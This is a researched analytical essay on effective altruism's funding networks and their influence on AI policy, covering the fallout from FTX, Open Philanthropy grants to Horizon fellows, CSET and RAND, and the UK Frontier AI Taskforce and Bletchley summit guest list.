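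Commenters posted these recollections on a web forum within days of the collapse, and they disagreed about some details. The recollections are still consistent with the findings of the law firm Mintz, which investigated for Effective Ventures, the charity that housed several of the movement's main organizations. Mintz found no evidence that the charity's leaders knew of the crimes (Longterm Wiki), but they could have ignored good reasons for distrust without suspecting fraud.

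According to Gamboa, Moskovitz thought the movement's ideas might share the blame because effective altruism had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's behavior or given him a way to rationalize it. One of these ideas is that a person who gives everything away should be indifferent to risk. Suppose a donor can repeatedly bet her whole fortune on a coin that comes up heads 51 percent of the time, doubling her money on heads and losing it all on tails. Each bet raises the average outcome by 2 percent, so if she cares only about the average, she will never stop. Her chance of having any money left after ten bets is about 1 in 840. One commenter added that the losses go beyond the donor's own fortune, because they also fall on customers and on everyone who shares her cause.

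Bankman-Fried used calculations to justify gambling, while longtermists use similar ones to argue for caution about AI. But anyone who trusts such calculations too much may be tempted to treat ordinary rules as obstacles. An official would be right to ask more questions of a longtermist organization after FTX. The episode has no bearing on signatories who became concerned about AI through working with it.

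### A grant offer to a far-right foundation

The Future of Life Institute faced a separate scandal on 13 January 2023, ten weeks before the pause letter. Expo, a Swedish anti-racist organization, revealed that in August 2022 the institute had promised $100,000 to a foundation that the editors of *Nya Dagbladet*, a Swedish online newspaper, were setting up. Expo describes the newspaper as pro-Nazi. The newspaper's editor-in-chief had written an editorial on Holocaust Remembrance Day that accused Jews of making false claims about mass murder, and another editor had urged readers to vote for a violent Nazi group.

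Max Tegmark, the institute's president, had signed the letter. When Expo asked him about it in December, he replied, "We have not approved grants to any person or organization in Scandinavia." He stopped answering after the reporters showed him his signature.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023) gives the institute's account. The institute made grants in seven steps, and the letter was part of the fourth, when it told applicants that it intended to pay them. Further checks in the fifth step found that the newspaper supported "ethnopluralism", a doctrine of separating ethnic groups. The institute rejected the proposal in November and paid nothing. The institute is the only source for the date of the rejection, but Expo reported nothing that contradicts it. The institute also said that Tegmark's mother had died on the day Expo first wrote.

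Tegmark's brother had written for the newspaper, so people suspected favoritism. The institute said that the brother was unpaid and would not have gained from the grant. Tegmark told VICE World News that the institute had not known how extreme the newspaper was.

The affair suggests that the institute was careless. It committed itself in writing before it had read enough of a newspaper whose views were easy to find, and its president then gave a reporter an answer that was misleading at best. The affair is poor evidence that the institute sympathized with the far right, since it withdrew once it had looked properly. The institute promised to ask for more information about unfamiliar applicants in future.

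### Reforms, reputation and the label

The movement's largest reform was to break up Effective Ventures. The charity agreed to pay $26.8 million to the FTX estate and announced that the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and other projects would become independent. It said this was everything it had received from FTX, though a commenter on a forum thread by habryka pointed to about $2.7 million more from 2018 and 2019. Separating the projects means that a future scandal at one need not bankrupt the others, but it would not have stopped any of them from trusting Bankman-Fried.

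It is hard to say how much the scandal hurt the movement's public reputation. In *Is Effective Altruism Now Defective?*, van Zuylen-Wood (2022) found members in New York commiserating in a bar. Rocky Schwartz, who ran the local group, remarked that bad actors throughout history had hidden behind a positive ideology. But members' fears are a poor guide to public opinion, and measuring a drop in approval would require a survey from before the collapse. The movement also already had many critics. Taillandier and colleagues cite philosophers who had been calling it politically conservative since 2015, years before FTX existed.

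AI safety groups had their own reasons to avoid the effective altruism label. Shazeda Ahmed had noticed forum advice not to mention it, and that advice must have become more attractive after Sam Bankman-Fried's conviction for fraud. In 2026 the Center for AI Safety described itself as a nonprofit that works "to reduce large-scale risks from advanced artificial intelligence". It was opening a Frontier Security Institute, whose chief operating officer had been acting US Secretary of Commerce, and it spoke of American national security. However, the center had described its purpose in similar terms from the start, so this wording does not show that it dropped a label it once used.

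A group may leave the label out simply because many of its staff and supporters do not belong to the movement. But a reader who learns about the connection later, for example from a bankruptcy filing, is likely to assume the group was hiding it.

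## Grants, fellows and think tanks in Washington

The Politico article that introduced effective altruism by reference to Bankman-Fried was the first in a series. Between October 2023 and March 2024, its reporter, Brendan Bordelon, traced money from Open Philanthropy and other donors to congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Semafor and Fortune covered some of the same subjects. Critics had been alleging orchestration since the spring, but Bordelon added names, sums and job titles to the allegation, and members of Congress took it up within months.

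### How a foundation's money reached Senate offices

In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for a first group of technology fellows, specialists who typically spend a year or two in government or at a think tank. The nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service pays their salaries, so a senator gets an AI expert without using the office budget. According to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay people who work in Congress or federal agencies.

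More than a dozen Horizon fellows had such posts by October 2023. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had chosen Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young to lead his work on AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow. Young's office said its fellow specialized in biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licenses for companies that build advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. His spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was helping with the licensing plan.

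Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Bordelon that fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have specific policy interests. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected to the use of an intermediary nonprofit, which he thought suggested an attempt to mask the source of the money. He compared the arrangement to a hypothetical one in which a pro-Israel lobby paid for foreign policy staff through an "ostensibly arm's-length foundation".

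Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered that the program pursued no policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said that Horizon had started the fellowship as a consultant to the foundation, but that even then the foundation took no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows.

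Open Philanthropy's own statements partly contradict the denial about screening. In a document from August 2022, it wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", but also that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Elsewhere it told applicants that the work would include "drafting legislation". It is fair to conclude that the program sought out people who worried about catastrophe and expected some of them to help write laws. These statements do not show whether fellows wrote anything their funder wanted and their senator did not, and the offices of Heinrich and Blumenthal both insisted that the senators made their own decisions.

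### The reported grants and the funder's records

Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures publish their grants, so anyone can check most of Bordelon's figures. The largest sums went to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that advises the government on technology and security, and to RAND, an older think tank that also works under government contracts.

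| Recipient and date | Politico's figure | Funder's figure |
|---|---|---|
| CSET, January 2019 | $55 million | $55 million |
| CSET, January 2021 | Not mentioned | $8 million |
| CSET, August 2021 | $42 million | $38.9 million |
| First Horizon fellows, 2022 | Nearly $3 million | Spokesman did not dispute it |
| Center for AI Safety, November 2022 | $5.2 million | $5.16 million |
| Center for AI Safety, April 2023 | Not mentioned | $4.03 million |
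| RAND (AI), April 2023 | $5.5 million | $5.5 million |
| RAND (biosecurity), May 2023 | $10 million | $14 million |

Most of the differences are small. The $42 million for CSET matches The Hoya's *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*, while Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* gives a lower figure. Open Philanthropy lists $4 million more for RAND's biosecurity work than Bordelon did, though it may have increased the grant after he wrote. On balance, his errors and omissions understated the foundation's spending, which suggests he wasn't trying to exaggerate it.

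Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* puts the first grant to the center in November 2022, the month FTX collapsed. FTX had apparently provided nearly all the center's income that year, but it is unclear whether the foundation was replacing a lost donor.

Open Philanthropy explained its thinking most fully when it launched CSET, in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Its staff argued that officials would soon face more demands to act on AI and needed good advice. They thought national security officials focused too much on technological superiority and too little on accidents and arms races. As with the 2015 AI research grants, they worried that the money might lead to harmful regulation, in this case by drawing "premature regulatory attention" to AI.

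The same page shows how a foundation can influence policy by funding people who already agree with it, with little need to tell them what to write. Open Philanthropy's staff chose CSET partly because of its first director, Jason Matheny, a former head of the intelligence agencies' research organization. They believed he was "unusually attentive to risks from emerging technologies" and broadly shared their interest in doing as much good as possible at a given cost. One member of his founding team had come from Open Philanthropy.

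Matheny later worked in the White House and then became head of RAND, which the foundation funded during his tenure. Open Philanthropy let him decide how to use the $5.5 million, and he divided it between a policy training program and a research fund. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, which compiles tax filings, lists $39.3 million from Good Ventures in 2023 and 2024, almost four-fifths of all the grants it lists for RAND since 2020. The filings leave out RAND's government contracts, so they do not show that the foundation paid for most of RAND's work.

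### A private licensing proposal and a presidential order

On 19 April 2023, between the pause letter and the extinction statement, Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, emailed several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organizations that eBay's founder established. He attached a detailed plan for licenses that would "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI systems and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He described the plan as "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet".

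RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, confirmed the email. He said Alstott had wanted the plan kept private because it was unfinished, and that Open Philanthropy's money had no bearing on RAND's recommendations. People in Washington circulate unfinished drafts all the time, and a plan that 40 staffers have seen is not much of a secret. But if a senator had adopted it, voters would have had no way to learn who proposed it. The only link between the plan and Open Philanthropy in Bordelon's account is that the foundation's gift to RAND came in the same month. Nor can the email explain why licensing became popular in the Senate, since Sam Altman publicly asked for it in May. (Critics said that licenses would protect the leading companies from competition.)

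Alstott's influence is easier to trace in the executive order that President Biden signed in October. Politico reported in December that RAND had played a key role in drafting it. *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role*, from Best of AI, says the report was based on one AI researcher's account and a recording of an internal RAND meeting. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, cited Politico's reporting in a letter to Matheny, which the committee published (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Politico had found that Alstott and colleagues gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and worked mainly on section 4, which requires developers to report on their most powerful models. Cruz added that the order included all six recommendations from Alstott's Senate testimony that September.

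RAND's spokesman described its help as initial recommendations for some provisions, so the dispute is about how much RAND contributed and at whose initiative. Liberty Nation quotes the researcher's complaint that RAND had gone from a "technical assistance operation" to an "influence operation" by proposing key provisions instead of helping officials draft their own.

It seems well established that RAND supplied ideas and some text for the order, but not that Open Philanthropy supplied them through RAND. Alstott had made his six recommendations in public, where any senator could question them, and the order required AI developers to submit reports but not to obtain the licenses he had proposed in April. Still, Open Philanthropy gave RAND more that year than the $15 million-plus reported in Politico's series. The total was $30 million, counting the biosecurity gift at its full size and a further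 $10.5 million in October, which is listed in Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*.

Six members of the House Science Committee, from both parties, soon raised a related worry in a letter to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The agency was setting up an AI Safety Institute and planned to fund outside research without an announced competition. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* (2023) quotes the members' complaint that AI safety groups often "hide behind secrecy" and "fail to provide evidence of their claims". The members did not name the intended recipients, but two anonymous sources told Politico that RAND was one. The letter's footnotes cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of work without academic peer review. NIST replied that it had decided nothing and was considering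 a competitive process.

### Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute

In March 2024, Bordelon reported in *The little-known AI group that got $660 million* that the Future of Life Institute, the organization behind the pause letter, began 2021 with $2.4 million. That May, Vitalik Buterin donated a huge holding of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu, which he had apparently received as a gift only days earlier. The institute's spokesman, Ben Cumming, put the donation's final value at $665.8 million.

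The institute had disclosed the gift in a European Union transparency filing in 2023, but few people noticed. For about a year, reporters looking for the money behind the pause letter focused on Elon Musk rather than the billionaire who had made the gift.

Most of the money was still unspent in 2024. Cumming said the "vast majority" had gone to a donor-advised fund, a charitable account from which a donor recommends grants over time, and to other nonprofits that manage assets. The institute had spent $180,000 on lobbying Congress in 2023, and Cumming said the law capped its lobbying at $1 million a year. It could spend more on grants. Four groups it funded were advising the government's new AI Safety Institute, and it planned to start three to five new organizations a year.

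Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, worried about the Future of Life Institute's influence on officials "who really don't understand the technologies very well". She was mostly concerned about what it might do with such a large gift. Buterin made the gift nearly two years before the pause letter, so it is poor evidence of a plan for 2023.

### Fellows paid for by technology companies

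Seven weeks after his first article, Bordelon (2023) described a very similar arrangement in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) had been sending scientists to work in Congress for 50 years. In July 2023 Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI, suggested to the head of AAAS over dinner that it send AI specialists quickly. By October six of them were working in the Senate. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia provided about 35 percent of the program's money.

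The companies, like Open Philanthropy, said they had no say in who became a fellow or where fellows worked. Horizon had contributed $150,000 to the new program. Two of the program's six fellows worked for Heinrich and Rounds, who already had Horizon fellows, so a senator's staff could include one AI expert funded by a foundation worried about extinction and another funded partly by the companies building AI.

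Stretton criticized both programs as conflicts of interest, which is more consistent than objecting to only one. His rule would probably end both in their present form. TechCongress, another fellowship, comes closer to meeting the rule. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman initially funded TechCongress, but it later stopped taking corporate money. Its founder, Travis Moore, considers it "a red flag" when applicants want to work only on AI, whereas Horizon recruits people for their knowledge of AI or biosecurity.

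Supporters and critics largely agree that senators accept such help because Congress has too few experts of its own. It closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 and pays too little to keep many specialists. Moore recalled that as a congressional aide he had to ask a big technology company to explain a cybersecurity bill, which made him "deeply uncomfortable". Zwetsloot said he hoped fellowships like Horizon's would one day be unnecessary. Until Congress hires more experts, offices that turn away outside money may rely on company lobbyists instead.

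The big technology companies spent far more on ordinary lobbying than the AI advocacy groups did. In 2022 Microsoft, Meta, Google, Apple and Amazon together put almost $69 million into federal lobbying, according to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023). The Center for AI Safety and the Center for AI Policy registered their first lobbyists only in late 2023, and each spent close to $100,000 in the last three months of that year, according to Bordelon's *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying*. In *Once You See the Big Tech Bias*, a critic of Bordelon's article put the imbalance at no less than 200 to one.

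That ratio is a poor measure of influence over AI policy. The $69 million covers everything the five companies lobbied about, and lobbying totals exclude grants to think tanks and salaries for fellows, where Open Philanthropy spent its money. Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist, thought the support for AI policy fellows and staff was "overwhelmingly lopsided" in the movement's favor. Each side could truthfully say the other was outspending it, depending on which spending it counted.

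### Documents, inferences and denials

Documents or the organizations' own statements support the core of Bordelon's reporting. The grants are on public websites, Horizon listed its fellows on its own website, and RAND confirmed the licensing email. Much of the rest is inference about what the money achieved. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, spoke of "planting various people in various places with appropriate funding". He feared that Congress would neglect the harm AI was already doing. Congress may have done so, but Bordelon did not identify a bill that failed because a fellow steered a senator away from it.

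*DC vs. Silicon Valley* (2023), another article in the series, describes the closest thing to direct pressure from a funder. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher, said that her superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security repeatedly urged researchers to focus on global catastrophes to win future grants from Open Philanthropy. The center replied that its work on large-scale biological threats began long before the foundation's first grant in 2016 and that the foundation had not paid it to study existential risks. Connell's account concerns biology rather than AI. If she is right, her managers were guessing what a donor would like, which can distort research even if the donor asks for nothing.

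Several other critics spoke anonymously because they feared losing funding from groups linked to effective altruism. One called the movement's presence in Washington "an epic infiltration". Their fear suggests that a single donor had become important enough to discourage criticism, even if it never punished anyone. Because the critics are anonymous, readers cannot judge whether they had rival interests.

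None of the articles contains an example of a funder dictating a bill, a think tank's report or either of the 2023 statements. Bordelon did not report that Open Philanthropy had asked for the extinction statement or seen a draft. This does not prove that funders never dictated a text, since reporters rarely see private conversations, but anyone who claims they did needs to provide evidence.

Other writers sometimes made his claims stronger when repeating them. Lazzaro wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence", although Horizon had published its fellows' biographies online. Cruz called the foundation "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning firms such as Anthropic and OpenAI. The foundation's main donors have had financial ties to both companies, but neither owns it.

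Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, profiled three new groups in the capital and wrote that most such groups had links to effective altruism, but these links were very different. Of the three, only the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy received money from Open Philanthropy, and that money came through another organization. Eric Gastfriend, who had co-founded an effective altruism group at Harvard, said he was funding Americans for Responsible Innovation himself. The AI Policy Institute had anonymous donors from technology and finance, which is a better reason for suspicion than its founder's past organizing student groups.

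A Senate hearing in September 2023 supports a more modest criticism. Alstott of RAND testified about the dangers of advanced AI alongside Dewey Murdick of CSET. Senator Mitt Romney said that Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Open Philanthropy was then funding both think tanks and had provided almost all of CSET's money. Each witness may have said exactly what he believed, and CSET said it chose its own research and that some of its staff emphasized present harms. But a senator who took the witnesses for unconnected sources of expert opinion would have overestimated their independence, as would an official who also relied on a Horizon fellow to assess their testimony.

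Some lawmakers were unconvinced despite the groups' money and access. Representative Ted Lieu, who had once said he was "freaked out" by advanced AI, told Politico in late 2023 that he was unsure it posed the kind of threat the Future of Life Institute described. He wondered why the same groups rarely asked him to regulate biased facial recognition. Representative Valerie Foushee called existential risks "distractions pulled from the world of science fiction".

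### The network and its critics since 2024

Industry soon fought back. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, a later Politico article, describes a loose campaign by IBM, Meta, Nvidia, Andreessen's firm and others that led some lawmakers to tone down their warnings. By then Lieu was co-chairing the House's AI task force and doubted that Congress needed to crack down on advanced systems. Lawmakers and lobbyists cited the lack of progress on any AI regulation as a sign of the industry's success, according to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. Congress had not passed a licensing law, which may have been Open Philanthropy's aim in placing fellows in the Senate.

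The fellowship nevertheless grew. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation written for donors, reports more than 50 fellows, working in places that include the State and Commerce departments, both houses of Congress and think tanks such as Brookings. Everyone who had finished the program stayed in policy or public service. This makes Horizon more useful to a government short of specialists and gives its original funder more influence. Founders Pledge is not neutral, because it recommends Horizon to donors and has given $1 million to RAND, whose president was on Horizon's board by September 2024.

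Open Philanthropy also kept supporting RAND. It gave $6 million to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center some time after July 2024, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center*, and another $2.5 million in May 2025, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving that November, but the controversy continued.

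In April 2026 reporters obtained government records about an earlier appointment. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how Matheny, while at the White House, used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to bring in Ben Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy. Buchanan later helped design limits on exports of advanced chips to China. Georgetown continued to pay his salary, but the federal government reimbursed it every month, so in his case taxpayers, not Open Philanthropy, covered the cost. Buchanan said he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The newspaper acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them.

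Two months later the New York Post publicized a report by the Bull Moose Project, an advocacy group, claiming that a donor network centered on Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the Post's article deceptive. The Post itself reported that about $611 million, roughly a tenth of the headline figure, had gone to political candidates, groups with undisclosed donors and AI safety organizations. The charge had become less accurate as it spread, since Bordelon's numbers had been close to the funder's records and sometimes below them.

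Technology companies were still courting the same congressional aides. That June, *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reported that an industry nonprofit had flown a dozen of them to Austin, where they met executives and lobbyists from companies including Google, Nvidia, Dell and Samsung. The companies wanted Congress to override state AI laws.

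## Advocates' access to the UK taskforce and the Bletchley summit

Some of the advocates worked directly with the government in London, whereas in Washington, donors who worried about AI paid for fellows and think tanks. Fourteen weeks after publishing the extinction statement, the Center for AI Safety was an official partner of a British taskforce with £100 million to spend.

### From a British ChatGPT to frontier risks

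The government originally had a different purpose for that money. On 24 April 2023 it announced a Foundation Model Taskforce to develop "safe and reliable" models that could rival ChatGPT and to build Britain's "sovereign" capabilities, according to Akin Gump's *The United Kingdom announces that it will devote £100 million* (2023). Foundation models are general-purpose AI systems, such as the language models behind chatbots.

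A month later, on 24 May, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In their joint statement, published by the UK government as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they reported discussing risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The company heads also agreed to work closely with the taskforce. The statement mentions no advocacy organization.

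The extinction statement came out six days later, with the same three executives among its signatories. Sunak shared it on Twitter. According to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*, he told broadcasters he wanted worried people to be "reassured", and cited his meeting with the company heads as a step he had already taken. Extinction was already on his agenda, but the Center for AI Safety's statement, signed by hundreds of experts, gave him a reason to talk about it again.

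On 18 June the government announced that Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, would chair the taskforce. In a Financial Times essay, summarized on 14 April in Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023), he had warned that "God-like AI" could bring about "the obsolescence or destruction of the human race", so his worry predates the extinction statement, though perhaps not the pause letter. Time's *Ian Hogarth* reports that he had invested in more than 50 AI companies and that what he heard from their founders made him uncomfortable. According to the UK government's press release, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he would report directly to Sunak and the technology secretary, and the taskforce would have a new emphasis on AI safety research in the run-up to a global summit that autumn.

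Hogarth renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September. Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), its first progress report, attributes the change to the risks that "frontier" models, the most capable ones, might pose. A system that writes software well could help with cyberattacks, and one that models biology well could help someone make a biological weapon. The report never mentions extinction. The center had warned of a danger to humanity, but within a few months British officials were mostly describing dangers to national security, which they already had agencies to deal with.

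### The advisory board, the recruits and the partners

Three of the advisory board's seven initial members were security officials: Anne Keast-Butler, director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, chief scientific adviser for national security. Two were the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano. Christiano had co-founded the Alignment Research Center and run a safety team at OpenAI. Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, represented public services.

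The vice chair, Matt Clifford, had co-founded Entrepreneur First, which invests in people who want to start technology companies, and he chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the government's funder of high-risk science. He was also one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit.

When Hogarth arrived in June, the department that housed the taskforce employed one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD. Hogarth then recruited Yarin Gal of Oxford as research director. David Krueger, the professor who says he initiated a statement on extinction, came from Cambridge to help plan the research. Other recruits had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft, Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and Stuart Russell's center at Berkeley. Hogarth wrote that the team had more than 50 years of collective experience in frontier AI. Five days later he told a House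 of Lords committee that 10 people on the team had such experience, an average of about five years each.

The progress report also named six outside partners:

| Partner | Planned work |
|---|---|
| ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for catastrophic risks | Assess risks "just beyond the frontier" before the summit |
| Redwood Research | Help with the same agenda |
| RAND (Jeff Alstott, Christopher Mouton and their team) | Help with the same agenda |
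| Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm | Study how frontier AI affects cybersecurity |
| Collective Intelligence Project | Develop tests of social effects, with both co-founders on secondment |
| Center for AI Safety | Work with scientists before the summit |

Hogarth wrote that the taskforce would work with Dan Hendrycks and his team "to interface with and enable the broader scientific community". This is vague, and it is unclear what the team did in the eight weeks left before the summit. Acting as a government's link to scientists was an unusual job for an advocacy organization, and the center had collected scientists' signatures in May to persuade governments. Researchers who thought extinction far-fetched might reasonably have preferred another intermediary.

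The partners included Trail of Bits, a commercial security firm, and the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on new forms of governance. Two others, the Center for AI Safety and RAND, had both received funding from Open Philanthropy, and RAND's Alstott had privately circulated a licensing plan in Washington that April.

### Who was invited to Bletchley

Clifford had said that attendance would be limited to about 100 people because the venue was small and the summit tightly focused (UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023)). On the eve of the summit, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) listed 27 governments besides Britain's own, 7 multilateral organizations and 40 companies and related bodies. Half of the 40 had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). The government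 listed another 46 organizations under "academia and civil society", which fall roughly into the following groups.

| Type of organization | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and their research centers | 18 | Stanford, Oxford Internet Institute, Mila |
| Academies and other research bodies | 8 | Royal Society, Alan Turing Institute, ARIA |
| Groups concerned with severe AI risks, and a funder | 7 | Center for AI Safety, Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy |
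| Rights and accountability groups | 6 | AI Now Institute, Algorithmic Justice League, Mozilla Foundation |
| General think tanks | 3 | Brookings, Carnegie Endowment, RAND |
| Others | 4 | Partnership on AI, Collective Intelligence Project |
| Trade unions | 0 | |

Some of these choices are debatable. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI systems, could join the third row, but the government listed it among the companies. Even so, the groups that worried about catastrophe had only about 15 percent of the places in this category, and the rights and accountability groups had nearly as many. This is evidence against the idea that the government admitted only groups that feared extinction. The absence of unions is more striking, since AI was already affecting people's jobs. Open Philanthropy also had its own place, alongside the organizations it funded.

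However, being on the guest list is weak evidence of influence. Clifford and the taskforce's partners had been working for weeks before most other guests arrived, and the government had already limited the main subject to frontier AI.

### Objections from journalists, peers and unions

Politico Europe published the first prominent investigation in September. Byline Times later recommended it to readers for its concerns about the Alignment Research Center and about the effect of "Silicon Valley doomers" on Sunak's agenda. In October the journalistic nonprofit The Citizens issued a briefing that attributed the summit's focus on existential risk to "a combined influence of Big Tech and Effective Altruism philosophy". The briefing formed the basis for the Byline Times article on the taskforce.

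The Citizens reported that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had invested in Clifford's company, which raised £130 million in 2022. Google had given Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal, about $10 million since 2016. Christiano advised Open Philanthropy and lived with its executive director when it gave $30 million to OpenAI, then his employer. Krueger had received about $2.3 million from funders linked to effective altruism.

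Some of these links matter more than others. Clifford had a clear potential conflict of interest, because he was helping to oversee an industry in which one of his company's investors ran a leading laboratory, and he was only on sabbatical from the company. The Google money is weaker evidence of bias, because Bengio had signed a letter asking Google, among others, to halt its most advanced work. Byline Times wrote that Krueger had "personally received" his grants, although research grants usually pay for a laboratory's staff and students. Christiano's case is the most awkward, because he sat on the advisory board while ARC Evals, part of the center he had co-founded, was a partner. It is unclear whether he had any say in choosing it. The Citizens did not show that any of these people had changed a decision to suit a donor, but it reasonably asked why the taskforce had not also chosen researchers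 "with a different outlook".

Members of the House of Lords put similar questions to Hogarth on 12 September. The Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records Baroness Harding observing that the advisory board included no ethicist and nobody from civil society. She reminded him that Mary Warnock, whose report had guided British policy on embryo research, was a philosopher, not a biologist. Hogarth asked for patience because he had been in the job for only 11 weeks, and he pointed to the board's family doctor as someone with a different point of view. He called the emphasis on security "a sequencing challenge" and promised more appointments. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, wondered why the Ministry of Defence was not doing this work, as its American counterpart was.

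The committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, asked Hogarth about his investments. He said he had gone through them with Sarah Munby, the department's most senior civil servant, and was selling valuable shares to do an unpaid job. When Stowell later asked for details, Munby (2023) replied that the department's usual rules applied and that she and Hogarth had signed a statement of the measures, but that she would not publish it because it was commercially sensitive.

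DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025), a register published by February 2025, is more informative. It lists four conflicting investments: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. Hogarth sold the first three at their June 2023 value, so he could not profit from any later rise while he was chair, and gave up any gain from the fourth. (Stability AI's head of policy had testified alongside him at the hearing and warmly welcomed his appointment.) These terms were strict, and the government would have faced less criticism that autumn if it had published them then. It disclosed less about the other appointees. Hogarth promised in his progress report that all appointments would follow the normal policy on conflicts, but the department did not answer when The Citizens asked what this meant in practice.

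Nine days before the summit opened, Byline Times (2023) complained that the public still had no guest list or exact agenda. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) describes an open letter that more than 100 organizations and individuals sent to Sunak on 30 October. Connected by Data, the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group coordinated the letter, and signatories included Amnesty International and the American union federation AFL-CIO. The signatories called the summit "a closed door event" that was too focused on remote risks, while people were already losing jobs to algorithmic decisions and facing biometric surveillance. They asked for "an equal seat at the table" for the communities most exposed to harm.

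The letter's signatories included two organizations on the guest list, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute. The signatories acknowledged that some civil society groups would attend but called their involvement "selective and limited".

The government could point to its consultations, including a roundtable that the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, held with civil society groups (UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction*). The British Academy hosted another on 12 October, one of four official events meant to inform the planning (British Academy's *Joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*). The academy's summary, *Possibilities of AI for the public good* (2023), explains that the government was consulting more widely because the summit would cover only the safety risks of frontier AI. This partly concedes the critics' point, because people with other concerns could discuss them, but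 mostly outside the summit.

### Expertise, networks and a prime minister's ambition

Hogarth said the advocates had access because few people had the necessary skills. He told the Lords that companies offered such researchers ten times what the government could pay. ARC Evals had already tested systems for OpenAI and Anthropic before their release, experience that few British civil servants could have had. Jean Innes, the incoming head of the Alan Turing Institute, agreed that most cutting-edge work was happening in industrial laboratories. A government that wanted to test these models quickly would almost inevitably have hired some people from companies and safety groups.

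But a shortage of engineers does not explain the absence of philosophers and trade unionists, who did not have competing offers at ten times a government salary. Hogarth's answer about sequencing was in effect about priorities. With 10 researchers and seven weeks left, the taskforce could reasonably concentrate on a few dangers, but the dispute was about which dangers should come first, and technical skill alone could not settle that.

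Personal networks probably affected who got the jobs. Krueger was a former student of Bengio's, and the taskforce chose a partner with close ties to one of its advisers. Hogarth also recruited publicly, appealing on Twitter to AI specialists and safety researchers anywhere in the world. Someone with no connection to the taskforce copied the appeal to the EA Forum in *UK Foundation Model Task Force expression of interest*, adding that Hogarth "seems to take X-risks from AI seriously". Anyone could respond, but forum readers heard about it early and had reason to expect a welcome, so their network could benefit even without favoritism.

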